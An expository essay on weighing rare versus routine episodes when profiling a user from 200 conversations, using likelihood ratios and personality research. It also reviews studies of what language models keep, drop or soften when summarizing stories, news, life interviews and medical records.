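An experiment by James Shanteau (1975) illustrates the mathematical standard for combining evidence. Participants saw beads from one of two boxes and judged which box they came from. Box A was 70% white and 30% red, and Box B was the reverse. A white bead is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as probable if the box is A as if it is B. This number is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favors the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the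 evidence is irrelevant. The combined ratio for independent pieces of evidence is the product of their individual ratios.

Two white beads give a ratio of 5.4, which corresponds to an 84% chance of Box A if both boxes were equally likely initially. Adding one white and one red bead doesn't change that probability, because their ratios cancel out. But participants' average estimate, already too cautious at 69.3% after two white beads, fell to 64.0% after one such pair and 60.6% after another.

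The same method applies to the invented user who once asked an assistant whether life has meaning. Suppose, for illustration, that reflective people raise the subject in 5% of their conversations and other people in 0.5%. A single conversation about meaning, taken alone, then favors "reflective" by a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.005 = 10.

Each of the other 199 conversations is weak evidence in the opposite direction. A reflective person avoids the subject 95% of the time and anyone else 99.5% of the time, so the ratio is 0.95/0.995, or about 0.955. One such conversation hardly matters, but 50 are enough to cancel the one about meaning. For the whole record, the ratio is

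10 × (0.95/0.995)^199 ≈ 0.001,

or about 1,000 to 1 against. The table shows how the result depends on the number of conversations about meaning, if the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

| Conversations about meaning, out of 200 | Odds that the person is reflective |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,500 to 1 against |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 against |
| 2 | 95 to 1 against |
| 3 | 9 to 1 against |
| 4 | 1.1 to 1 in favor |
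| 5 | 12 to 1 in favor |

The single conversation does count, because without it the odds against the user being reflective would be about ten times as long. A reader who calls this user reflective gives that conversation roughly the right weight but wrongly ignores the other 199.

The starting odds matter as well. If only one person in five is reflective, the odds start at 4 to 1 against. By itself, the conversation about meaning would change them to 2.5 to 1 in favor, but the full record would bring them to about 4,000 to 1 against.

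### What changes if conversations are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the conversations are independent given whether the person is reflective, and if each has the same 5% or 0.5% chance of turning to the meaning of life. Neither assumption is realistic.

Some conversations give a person little opportunity to show a trait. The invented user has 110 conversations about spreadsheets and email, and perhaps even a reflective person would never bring up the meaning of life in them. Those conversations would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they wouldn't be evidence either way. If the original rates held for the remaining 90, the odds would be only about 6 to 1 against.

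People also have habits that affect all their conversations at once. Suppose that one reflective person in ten discusses such questions with friends and raises them with an assistant no more often than unreflective people do. Even thousands of conversations about cooking would not rule out that the user is one of these people, so the odds against "reflective" could never rise much above 10 to 1.

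Dependence between conversations can also make a person seem more reflective than they are. Suppose a user asks about the meaning of life in 10 of 200 conversations, all in the week after a funeral. Treating the 10 as independent gives odds of about 1.5 million to 1 in favor of "reflective". But they probably have a single cause. If the whole week counts as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds become about 660 to 1 against. The ten conversations may be strong evidence of the user's state that week but very weak evidence of a lasting trait.

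A profile writer rarely knows enough to choose between these models. The calculation is still useful because it shows that ordinary conversations are evidence too, and that the dates and circumstances of unusual ones matter.

### When one fact should outweigh the rest

Some single acts deserve a lot of weight. Edward Jones and Keith Davis (1965), in *From Acts to Dispositions*, argued that people learn most about someone from acts that circumstances don't explain. In an experiment they drew on, participants listened to interviews with job applicants. When an applicant showed the personality the job required, participants could not tell whether it was real or put on for the interview. They were much more confident in their judgments of applicants who showed the opposite personality, since those applicants had nothing to gain by it.

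In *Diagnostic Value Underlies Asymmetric Updating of Impressions in the Morality and Ability Domains*, Peter Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2013) found that participants revised their impressions of a person more after immoral acts than after moral ones, and more after displays of high ability than of low ability, as Skowronski and Carlston's account would predict.

Likelihood ratios can express that account in numbers. If dishonest people steal on 10% of the occasions when they could and honest people on 0.1%, one theft has a ratio of 100 in favor of dishonesty. Each occasion when the person could have stolen but didn't has a ratio of 0.9, so about 44 such occasions would cancel one theft.

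Rarity alone doesn't make an episode informative about a person. If people of every personality ask about import duties on cellos in one conversation out of 10,000, the question stands out in a record, but its likelihood ratio is 1 for any trait, so it isn't evidence about the person's character.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a single decisive fact. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg, and no sensible person would stick with the formula. This one fact overrides a well-established *base rate*, even though the formula's data may include no broken legs.

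Meehl did not mean this as general permission to make exceptions. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question, but most reasons for setting a base rate aside are neither easy to verify nor nearly conclusive. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that clinicians who are free to override a statistical prediction find too many exceptions and make their predictions worse overall.

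For a profile, the equivalent of the broken leg might be a single mention of a severe nut allergy. Suppose people with such an allergy mention it in 1% of conversations, and people without one claim to have it in one conversation in a million, perhaps as a joke or in role-play. The mention then favors the allergy by 10,000 to 1. Counting the other 199 conversations, which don't mention it, lowers this only to about 1,350 to 1. The full record therefore strongly supports the allergy, while it counts against "reflective" by about as much, even though the allergy and the meaning of life each come up in just one of the 200 conversations.

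The profile should include the allergy even if the evidence were weaker, because leaving out a real allergy is much worse than including a false one. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the profile should mention the allergy whenever its probability is above about 0.1%.

*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* argues that it can be useful to remember extreme events more strongly than ordinary ones. People can consider only a few possible outcomes before they act, and if they picked these in proportion to their probability, they would usually miss a rare disaster. The paper's model therefore gives each memory a strength proportional to |*u* − *ū*|, where *u* is how good or bad the event was and *ū* is a reference point from past experience. The resulting estimates lean toward extreme outcomes, but they are more accurate overall because they vary less from one occasion to the next.

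If a memory keeps 5 of 200 conversations at random, it has a 97.5% chance of losing the only one that mentions an allergy. This is a reason to favor unusual events when a decision has high stakes. But a memory full of extreme events is a poor guide to what someone's days are usually like, unless it also stores how often each kind of event occurred.

### Why ordinary behavior matters

Many ordinary days together can tell us a lot about a person, even though a single one tells us little. In *The Stability of Behavior*, Seymour Epstein (1979) measured people's feelings and behavior repeatedly over several weeks. Measurements from one day predicted those from another poorly, but averages over many days were stable because the accidents of particular days largely canceled out.

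The Spearman-Brown formula, which is standard in psychological testing, shows how quickly this happens. If two single days correlate at *r*, two averages of *k* days each correlate at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With a correlation of 0.2 between single days, averages over 14 days correlate at 0.78 and averages over 200 days at 0.98. Like the calculation about reflective people, the formula assumes that chance influences on one day don't carry over to the next.

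For *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), William Fleeson had participants report several times a day how they were behaving, such as how talkative or organized they were. One person's behavior typically varied at least as much between reports as average behavior varied between people, yet each person's average hardly changed over time. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of states. On this view, outgoing and reserved people are both sometimes talkative and sometimes quiet, but outgoing people are talkative more often.

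A single extreme episode is hard to interpret because almost anyone could occasionally act that way. A furious message could come from an irritable person on a typical day or from a calm person on the worst day of the year. A reader can tell which only by looking at the rest of the record.

Averages can also hide important behavior. Someone who is patient with colleagues every day and cruel to a partner once a month would seem mild on average, and a profile based on that average would leave out the cruelty, which the partner most needs others to know about. Reporting behavior separately for each setting would fix this, which also requires more than one episode.

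### How the purpose changes the weight

The right weight for an unusual episode therefore depends on what the profile will be used for. Morewedge and Todorov similarly noted that atypical acts may be a good guide to what someone is capable of, though they don't represent how the person usually behaves. One violent act may be enough to justify a safety plan but still be a bad basis for predicting how the person will behave on an ordinary day. The table applies this reasoning to the invented user, supposing that one of the cooking conversations also mentioned a severe nut allergy.

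| Question | Weight of the conversation about meaning | Weight of the mention of an allergy |
|---|---|---|
| What does this user usually ask about? | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Is this user a reflective person? | Strong evidence in favor, which 199 others outweigh | None |
| What ingredients should a recipe avoid? | None | Decisive |
| How was this user feeling that week? | Possibly a lot | Almost none |

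An assistant that writes a profile for later use often doesn't know which of these questions will come up, but it can still treat the episodes differently. It should record the allergy as a fact, since the user will probably still have it next year. Most of its description of what the user is like should be about the spreadsheets, cooking and home repairs. If it mentions the conversation about meaning at all, it should include the date and the words "once in 200 conversations".

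## What do language models keep when they shorten or retell a text?

A 32-word profile of 200 conversations leaves out nearly everything, so what a reader learns about the person depends largely on what the model keeps. Researchers have studied these choices mostly with stories, news articles and scientific writing. In some experiments, models kept threats and gossip better than duller details, while in others they wrote summaries that were calmer than the originals.

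### Passing a story down a chain

In a *transmission chain*, one person reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and so on, as in the game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularized the method in *Remembering* (1932). *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* lists three changes that retelling tends to produce: leveling (the story gets simpler), sharpening (some details become more prominent) and assimilation (the story comes to fit what the teller already believes). A model would be sharpening a person's history if it overweighted vivid episodes, and leveling it if it dropped them.

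Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tried the method on the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They gave it a story and asked for a shorter summary, adding that it could omit information if necessary. They then gave it its own summary with the same request, and did this once more to produce a third summary. They ran five chains for each of five experiments and counted which details survived. The materials came from earlier experiments with people, and the researchers preregistered their predictions, recording them before they started.

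The first story was about a couple who invited the husband's boss to dinner. Some details fit gender stereotypes, such as the wife cooking, and others didn't, such as the wife going out for drinks with friends beforehand. In the second story, a girl flying to Australia sat near a man with a nasty cold but got a seat in business class. The third experiment compared social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, with nonsocial information, such as the student oversleeping.

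The fourth experiment used statements about products that a friend was thinking of buying. The statements about a running shoe included a warning that its straps could cause sprained ankles, a warning that its fabric might smell, and a description of how the company customized it. The fifth used two invented creation myths with negative, social and biologically strange details, such as a character's chin hairs turning into spiders.

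ChatGPT favored the same kinds of content that people had favored. The table shows how much more of that content it kept, in percentage points.

| Content ChatGPT kept more of | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 5.8 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 11.7 |
| Social information | Nonsocial information | 32.1 |
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52.3 |
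| Negative statements without a threat | Neutral statements | 7.0 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange details | Other details | 7.6 |

The flight story also had ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. ChatGPT usually interpreted these details negatively, so it sometimes made the story more negative in addition to keeping its negative parts.

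### Vividness or relevance?

The large advantage for threats may reflect good judgment. Someone about to buy running shoes needs to know about sprained ankles more than about smells. PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023) quotes an example with a similar distinction between advice for a climber, which should give prominence to a storm warning, and a news summary, which shouldn't exaggerate threats. Relevance may also explain part of the advantage for social information, since an affair with a professor is probably more important to a story than oversleeping.

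The evidence is weakest for strange content. The 7.6 points in the last row combine strange content with negative and social content, so they don't show how much strangeness contributed. The first experiment also suggests that ChatGPT doesn't favor everything that stands out. When people retold the dinner story, their early versions kept more of the details that contradicted stereotypes, and only later versions favored the stereotypical ones. ChatGPT favored the stereotypical details from the first step.

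The experiments also used few stories. All five chains in each experiment began from the same material, and ChatGPT's answers varied little between chains. The low p-values are therefore good evidence that this version of ChatGPT would treat these stories the same way again, but poor evidence of how it would treat other stories.

*From Storytelling to Facebook* used a cleaner design with 1,080 human participants, in which each story had two versions that differed in a single detail. In one version of a story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the likely source was contaminated feces. Comparing what a language model keeps from each version would come closer to isolating the effect of disgust.

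Acerbi and Stubbersfield attributed ChatGPT's biases to its training text. People pass on threats and gossip more readily than dull facts, so their writing probably contains a lot of such content, and a model trained on it may reproduce the pattern. Acerbi and Stubbersfield therefore expected later models to share most of these biases. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* also takes the result as a sign that the biases operate outside the laboratory.

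Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the five experiments on a newer model. Research on a different bias gives some reason for caution about assuming that newer models would behave the same way. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, and a 2023 study found the same tendency in OpenAI's text-davinci-003. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) looked for it in newer models and found a clear case only in Google's small Gemma-3-4b-it. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no such effect on truth ratings and displayed mild skepticism toward repeated content.

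### Fifty retellings instead of three

Most of the change in Acerbi and Stubbersfield's chains happened at the first step, as it had with people, so a single summary was enough to produce the biases. But small shifts can add up over a longer chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models and 20 starting texts. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step, software measured the text's length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language).

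The researchers were looking for *attractors*, which are values that texts' scores drift toward wherever they start. Suppose a text with a score of *x* ends a 50-step chain with an average score of *a* + *sx*. If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the score toward *a*/(1 − *s*), which is the attractor. Its strength is 1 − *s*. With invented values of *a* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.5, the attractor is 0.6. On a positivity scale from −1 to 1, a gloomy text that starts at −0.6 would reach 0 after one chain, 0.3 after two and 0.45 after three.

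Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. Positivity changed little when models only rephrased a text, but it drifted upward when they continued the text or took inspiration from it. In general, looser instructions produced stronger attractors.

Results from the first step often did not predict later results well. When models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that distortions also accumulate when models translate a text repeatedly, although suitable prompts can reduce them.

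These results are relevant to any profile that a model updates by rewriting the previous version. If the invented user had quoted an insult from the quarrel with their sister, the insult would probably disappear after a few updates, but the quarrel might remain. Perez and colleagues measured the tone of whole texts and did not track which events remained.

### Shortening a summary step by step

Researchers can also find out what a model treats as important by asking it for shorter and shorter summaries. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models summarize the same texts in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They assumed that a model drops the least important information first, so whatever remains in the 10-word summary is the most important.

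To track this, they used a model to write questions that texts of a certain kind usually answer, such as which condition a clinical trial treated. A second model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into separate claims. A summary's score on a question is the share of those claims it supports. If the full answer has six claims and a 20-word summary supports three of them, the score is 0.5.

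The texts were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of research papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics, and transcripts of meetings. Even 10-word summaries of the trials usually covered the trial's focus and the condition it treated. The trial's design and the statistical significance of its results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

Only 26% of the trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently. Trienes and colleagues concluded that models don't simply prioritize whatever is common in a type of text. However, "common" here refers to how many documents mention a topic, which is different from how often it comes up in one person's record.

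The researchers also directly asked the models and 18 people with relevant expertise, including physicians for the trials, how important each question was. The table gives the average correlations across models, where 1 means the same order of priorities and 0 means no relationship.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Priorities in a model's summaries, between repeated runs | 0.98 |
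| A model's direct ratings, between repeated runs | 0.45 |
| A model's direct ratings and the priorities in its summaries | 0.33 |
| Models' direct ratings and experts' ratings | 0.32 |
| Priorities in models' summaries and experts' ratings | 0.24 |

Each model was therefore very consistent in what it kept but much less consistent in what it called important. For example, physicians rated the importance of reported statistical results at 5 out of 5 and models rated it at 4.0 when asked directly, but the priority of these results in the models' summaries worked out to only 2.5 on the same scale. Asking a model whether it gave a vivid episode too much weight would be a poor substitute for checking its summaries. The correlation between ratings and summaries was higher than average for the best models, at 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, so current models may do better still.

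The models' summaries had a correlation of 0.24 with the experts' ratings, barely higher than the 0.22 for a baseline that selected material at random. But the experts often disagreed with each other. Their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meetings and only 0.16 for astrophysics. They also rated questions in the abstract, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries themselves.

A researcher could test profiles the same way, by asking for a profile of the invented user at each of the five lengths and noting when each topic disappears. If the 10-word profile still mentioned the conversation about the meaning of life but not cooking or home repairs, the model would be giving that conversation a very high priority, though not necessarily because it is vivid. However, Trienes and colleagues used technical texts, so their results are a weak guide to how models summarize a life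 story.

### Looking inside the models

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters to an LLM?*, combined a similar method with an analysis of the models' internal workings. Seven models each wrote ten summaries, from 10 to 100 words long, of every text in a set of 3,919 news articles, chat conversations and French call-center dialogues. The researchers measured a word's importance by the share of the ten summaries that contained it. Names, main actors and central events scored highest, and supporting details scored in the middle.

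The models' priorities resembled each other more than they resembled those of older statistical methods, and human summaries fell in between. Models from the same family, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, were especially alike. Trienes and colleagues found no consistent family resemblance, perhaps because they compared claims instead of words. Two models that make the same point in different words agree when compared by claims but not when compared by words.

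Language models contain *attention heads*, which calculate how much the processing of each word should draw on each of the others. For each head, Zhou and colleagues ranked the words by the total attention they received before the model began to write, then compared this ranking with the words' importance in the finished summaries. They scored how well the two rankings agreed on the top ten words, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For a small Llama model summarizing chats, 505 of 512 heads scored at least 0.5, and one of the best averaged 0.77. The match was much weaker for news.

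They also trained small programs, called *probes*, to predict a word's importance from the model's internal activity. The probes worked best on the middle and later layers. They scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than probes trained on copies of the models with randomized settings, so the predictions depended on what the models had learned. Larger models did not consistently give better predictions.

The model therefore already has information about what a summary will include while it is processing the text. But Zhou and colleagues did not change the model's internal activity to see whether the summaries changed too, so they did not establish that this activity causes the selection. They also measured how important words were, but not how emotional or unusual they were. A probe could help researchers study vividness if they compared its predictions for vivid and plain descriptions of the same event.

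### Emotional language in political writing

*Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) tested whether emotional texts get more space in summaries. The study used 907 political controversies from The Flip Side, which collects American commentary from the left and the right. For each controversy, 11 models received about ten passages and summarized each side's view. The researchers kept only the first sentence of each summary because the human summaries used for comparison were one sentence long.

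Deas and McKeown found that models drew less on both the most and the least *arousing* passages, where an arousing passage is one with many words associated with intense emotion. The human summaries showed the same pattern more weakly, and among the models it was weakest in the largest. Deas and McKeown had expected models to draw more on arousing passages.

They suggested that passages with unusual amounts of emotional language may express views that differ from the rest, which are hard to fit into a shared summary. If so, standing out was a disadvantage, whereas psychologists found it was an advantage when people saw one conspicuous item among ordinary ones. But a one-sentence summary of what one political side believes has to state common ground, so rare opinions are less likely to be included, however they are worded. A profile of a person doesn't have to do this, because it can mention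 several unrelated things.

Arousing language is also only a rough stand-in for vividness. A furious passage full of abstract insults would score higher than a precise, memorable description of a quiet scene. Deas and McKeown compared passages that already differed in many ways, so they could not isolate the effect of emotional wording.

The order of the passages had a clearer effect. Every model drew most on the first passage, although Llama-3.3 (70B) and GPT-4o were less affected than the others. An early episode in a person's record might therefore receive extra space whether or not it is vivid.

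### How summaries change the tone

A summary can also change how an event feels to the reader. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected the summaries that AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced for 13,777 American political news articles. They used software to rate the emotions in each article and its three summaries.

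| Emotion | Articles with it that got a calmer summary | Articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The researchers also measured how engaging the writing was, meaning how vivid and attention-grabbing. Summaries were less engaging than the original for 78.0% of the 2,305 most engaging articles, and more engaging for 39.9% of the 242 least engaging. Most summaries ended up in the middle, in a dense and detached style, whatever the original's style.

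The software's mistakes probably inflate both columns of the table. Its ratings matched human ones 85% of the time for negativity, 80% for anger and 74% for fear. If it wrongly labels a calm article as fearful and then labels the summary correctly, the summary will seem to have removed fear that was never there. But random mistakes would not make summaries calmer overall, and the summaries were calmer on all three measures.

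Xia and colleagues examined articles whose summaries had a worse emotional tone than the original in all three browsers, including 70 articles that had expressed no fear and 159 that had been neutral. The summaries had usually condensed criticism or tension into blunt statements and dropped the surrounding hedges and mitigating context. One article discussed a proposal for "DOGE dividend" checks over 20 paragraphs and quoted both sides, but its summaries opened by stating that the checks were almost certainly not going to happen. Another article reported that a fire was under control before explaining how it had started, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

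In these cases, the added emotion came mainly from the selection and order of facts, not from invented ones. A profile could mislead in the same way. "The user quarreled with their sister" accurately summarizes one message, but it leaves a worse impression than the full record if the next message describes how they made up.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested four older or smaller models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They classed each text and its summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the two classes differed in 21.86% of cases on average. Reversals between positive and negative were rare.

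Summaries shifted product reviews mostly toward neutral, but shifted interviews toward and away from neutral at more similar rates. Depending on the model, 9.5% to 28.1% of review summaries turned a positive or negative review into a neutral text, while only 2.4% to 3.1% made a neutral review positive or negative. Among interview summaries, 11.2% to 15.5% moved to neutral and 9.7% to 11.5% moved away from it, usually by making a neutral interview negative.

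### Keeping an event while softening its tone

Many of these seemingly conflicting findings measure different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events survived, while Xia and colleagues rated the emotional tone of the finished text. If the invented user had written, "She threw a plate at the wall and screamed that she never wanted to see me again," a model might reduce this to "The user has a difficult relationship with their sister." That summary would count as keeping a negative social event under the first measure and as making the text calmer under the second.

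The softer sentence may be more misleading, because it presents one evening as a lasting condition. It can also take up as much of the profile, so a calmly worded profile can still give a rare episode too much space.

*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* supports this explanation. In that experiment, 1,068 people rated the overall emotions in a story, and the ratings stayed stable as ChatGPT retold it. The paper points out that Acerbi and Stubbersfield tracked only details from the original, whereas the raters also read what ChatGPT had added. It suggests that ChatGPT may keep specific negative details while adding material that balances them.

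The type of text probably matters too. A story usually depends on its conflicts, so a summary of the student's day that omitted the affair would miss the point. But a summary of ten political commentaries can leave out the angriest one and still describe the general view. A record of 200 mostly unrelated conversations is more like the commentaries than the story. However, a request to describe what someone is like could lead a model to produce a story from the record, and the few emotional conversations would be the obvious material for it.

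Newer models may also be less drawn to negative content than the ChatGPT of January 2023, since developers have changed how they train models. But age cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-3.5, from the same generation as that ChatGPT, was among the models whose texts lost their toxicity in the telephone game. It also moved product reviews toward neutral much more often than away from it. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and found no large shift in the level of toxicity or positivity that texts drifted toward. The tendency to soften may therefore come partly from the text the models were first trained on.

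Product design could also contribute. The browser features ran with instructions that Xia and colleagues could not see, and Edge introduced 3.5% of its summaries as "neutral". The same model might produce a very different summary in an assistant instructed to note anything emotionally important about a user.

A test of profiles would therefore have to record which episodes a profile mentions and compare the intensity of its wording with that of the original. A model that mentions nearly every quarrel in bland language would then score high on selection and low on intensity.

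## What do models keep when the text is a person's life?

A person's history often lacks the obvious main point that news articles and short stories usually have, and the events that affected the person most may take up only a few minutes of their account. Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Story Gets Told?*, had three language models summarize the life stories of 154 American adults. The stories came from a study in which an interviewer asked people to imagine their life as a book and describe its main chapters. The answers averaged about 3,000 words and covered subjects such as violence, addiction and falling in love.

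The interviews are private, so the researchers could only use models that ran on their own computers. They chose two small Llama models and a small Qwen model. Each model wrote five summaries of every story. The researchers asked for five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, followed by a list of the person's core values.

One example in the paper is a woman with a happy childhood, an office career and three children. A human-written summary of her story mentions her parents' money troubles and her two brothers' severe health problems. It also says that she felt too overwhelmed during training to take her first job. A Llama summary leaves all of this out. It describes her as excelling at work and lists gratitude, resilience and contentment among her themes. The Llama summary is shorter than the human one, but it does include her interest in ballroom dancing.

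### Measuring words instead of events

Subbiah and colleagues measured how many of a summary's words also appeared in the interview, and used software to compare the meaning of the two texts. They also used word lists to compare psychological content, such as references to family or work, how pleasant and intense the emotions were, and how powerful, warm or competent the person seemed.

If a measure has the value *d* in the interview and averages *s* in a model's summaries, the change is

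2(*s* − *d*)/(|*s*| + |*d*|).

If 2% of the words in an interview and 4% of the words in the summaries concern family, the score is 2 × (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. For word counts, this score is the representation ratio on a different scale, since a ratio of *r* gives a score of 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1). The score is −2 when a category disappears from the summary and approaches 2 as the category becomes more overrepresented.

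Most scores rose between interview and summary, perhaps because summaries contain more information per word. Speech contains a lot of filler, and removing it raises the share of nearly everything else. A higher share of sad words therefore doesn't show that a model emphasized sad events. The researchers mainly used these scores to compare groups of people, and the scores don't show which events a summary kept.

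The evidence about events comes from three psychology research students who were already working with the interviews. They read eight interviews in full and evaluated the models' summaries of them.

### An episode's place and its force

One man in the study described early success at school, followed by a progression into addiction that he connected with his family. According to a summary, his entire life had revolved around addiction. This reduced his life to one part and left out the context that helped explain it.

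But the psychologists repeatedly noted the opposite problem, that summaries omitted or glossed over serious events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death. A woman had talked in depth about being molested as a child, and the summary didn't mention it. Another summary mentioned the murder of someone's father, but only matter-of-factly.

These examples involve two errors. A summary can give an episode the wrong *place* in a life, by making it too central or leaving it out. It can also change the episode's emotional *force*. The invented sentences below describe a man who was 19 when his brother died. He could hardly get out of bed for a year, then recovered and had a long career and a family.

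| | Force kept | Force drained |
|---|---|---|
| **Place exaggerated** | His life fell apart when his brother died, and he never got over it. | A family bereavement has been the central event of his life. |
| **Place kept in proportion** | His brother died when he was 19, and for a year he could hardly get out of bed. | He experienced a family loss at 19. |

A single score for "bias toward vivid events" would combine these errors, and they could cancel out when a sentence exaggerates an episode's place in the person's life but describes it calmly. The summary that mentioned the murder kept the event but described it less forcefully.

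Summaries can also exaggerate what a person said. One Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few positive interactions with white people. In a summary, this became "hatred for white people", which replaced a description of the person's circumstances with a hostile attitude.

A model can change the force of a person's account even when it doesn't need to shorten it. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that models rewriting personal narratives used fewer contractions and less first person. In one example, a young person who couldn't stop crying after a breakup began, "We'd been friends since year 9". When asked for a general improvement, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 changed this to "We had been friends since Year 9". One such change hardly matters, but many could make a distressed person sound composed. The effect may depend on the kind of text, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written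 Language* (2026) found that models added emotional words when they edited argumentative essays.

### How far the psychologists' comments go

Subbiah and colleagues planned to measure omissions directly by asking the psychologists how comprehensive each summary was and whether it left out anything significant. But the psychologists mistakenly thought the summaries covered the entire interviews instead of just the part about life chapters, so the researchers dropped those questions. They also removed written comments that depended on the misunderstanding, but complaints about missing or muted events were still common among the rest.

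The paper therefore has good examples of exaggeration and omission but no count of either. The written comments suggest that omission was more common, though they cover only eight people, with two or three raters for each. The raters gave the same score 58% of the time on the remaining four-point scales and yes-or-no questions.

The three models are also a weak guide to current ones. All had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Subbiah and colleagues warn that larger models may not do better, because the smallest of the three produced the fewest stereotypes, but a comparison within that range is little evidence about much larger models.

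### The pull toward resilience and growth

The models most often listed resilience, family and personal growth as values. The prompt explains part of this, since few people would call grief or regret a core value. The interviewees may also have emphasized these themes themselves, and the counts don't separate what people said from what the models tended to emphasize. However, the researchers found that the models described events more positively than the interviewees had experienced them. They connected this with earlier research on fiction, which found that models often end stories with growth.

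A summary can give the model's positive interpretation of an event without stating what happened. Someone who reads only "She has shown great resilience" can infer that something bad happened but can't tell whether it was abuse, illness or a lost job.

### Does safety training remove painful events?

Subbiah and colleagues suggest that the model may have left the childhood abuse out of the summary because of safety training, in which developers teach a model to avoid harmful content. They did not test this explanation.

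Safety training plausibly explains why the summaries left out the sexual abuse of a child, a subject that developers treat with particular caution. It explains the other examples less well. The summaries also left out a brother's death, which developers have little reason to train models to avoid, and one summary included a murder, which is closer to the subjects that safety training targets.

The prompt may be a better explanation. Someone can talk at length about abuse without describing it as a source of meaning, so a model that followed the instructions closely could leave the abuse out, even if it was the worst thing that happened to them.

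Researchers could test both explanations by having the same model summarize the interviews before and after safety training, asking each time for the main events in one prompt and for sources of meaning in another. The prompt would be responsible if the abuse were missing only from the summaries about meaning, and the training would be responsible if the abuse were missing from both kinds of summary, but only after safety training.

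### The same event in a man's record and a woman's

The models also treated groups of people differently, although most of the shifts were small. White men's stories became more positive than those of some other groups. When the prompt identified the interviewee as a Black man, all three models became less likely to list self-awareness or growth among his values. The psychologists found racial stereotypes in 8% to 21% of the summaries of Black interviewees, depending on the model, and in none of the summaries of white interviewees. They also found more gender stereotypes in summaries of men than of women.

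These comparisons involve different people with different lives. Rickman (2025) isolated the effect of gender in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. He took 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in London, and made a copy of each with only the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarized both versions.

Google's Gemma often described the same event differently for men and women. In its summary of one man's record, it wrote that he had been referred for reassessment after a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck. For a woman with an identical record, it wrote only that the text described her current situation and healthcare needs. In another pair, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but called the woman's "subsequent health complications".

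Across all its summaries, Gemma used words about physical health 5% more often for men than for women, and words about mental health 8% more often. Llama 3 showed no significant difference. The models almost never invented a diagnosis, so the gap came mainly from what Gemma left out of women's summaries.

A broken neck is equally serious for a man and a woman, so an event's seriousness doesn't guarantee that it will appear in a summary. Rickman's results don't cover some of the most dramatic events. He excluded records that mentioned domestic violence because swapping the person's gender would not have produced a comparable situation.

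### What goes missing from medical and counseling records

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The comments were mostly positive, but physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented information.

Studies have produced conflicting results on whether models' summaries of hospital stays are more complete than physicians'. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) examined 100 hospital stays in New York. Senior physicians rated summaries from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as more complete than those by physicians, but with slightly more false statements. Junior doctors had first spent three minutes editing each summary, so the ratings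 don't measure the models' unaided work. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, which covered 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital, clinicians rated the models' versions as less complete and about equally correct.

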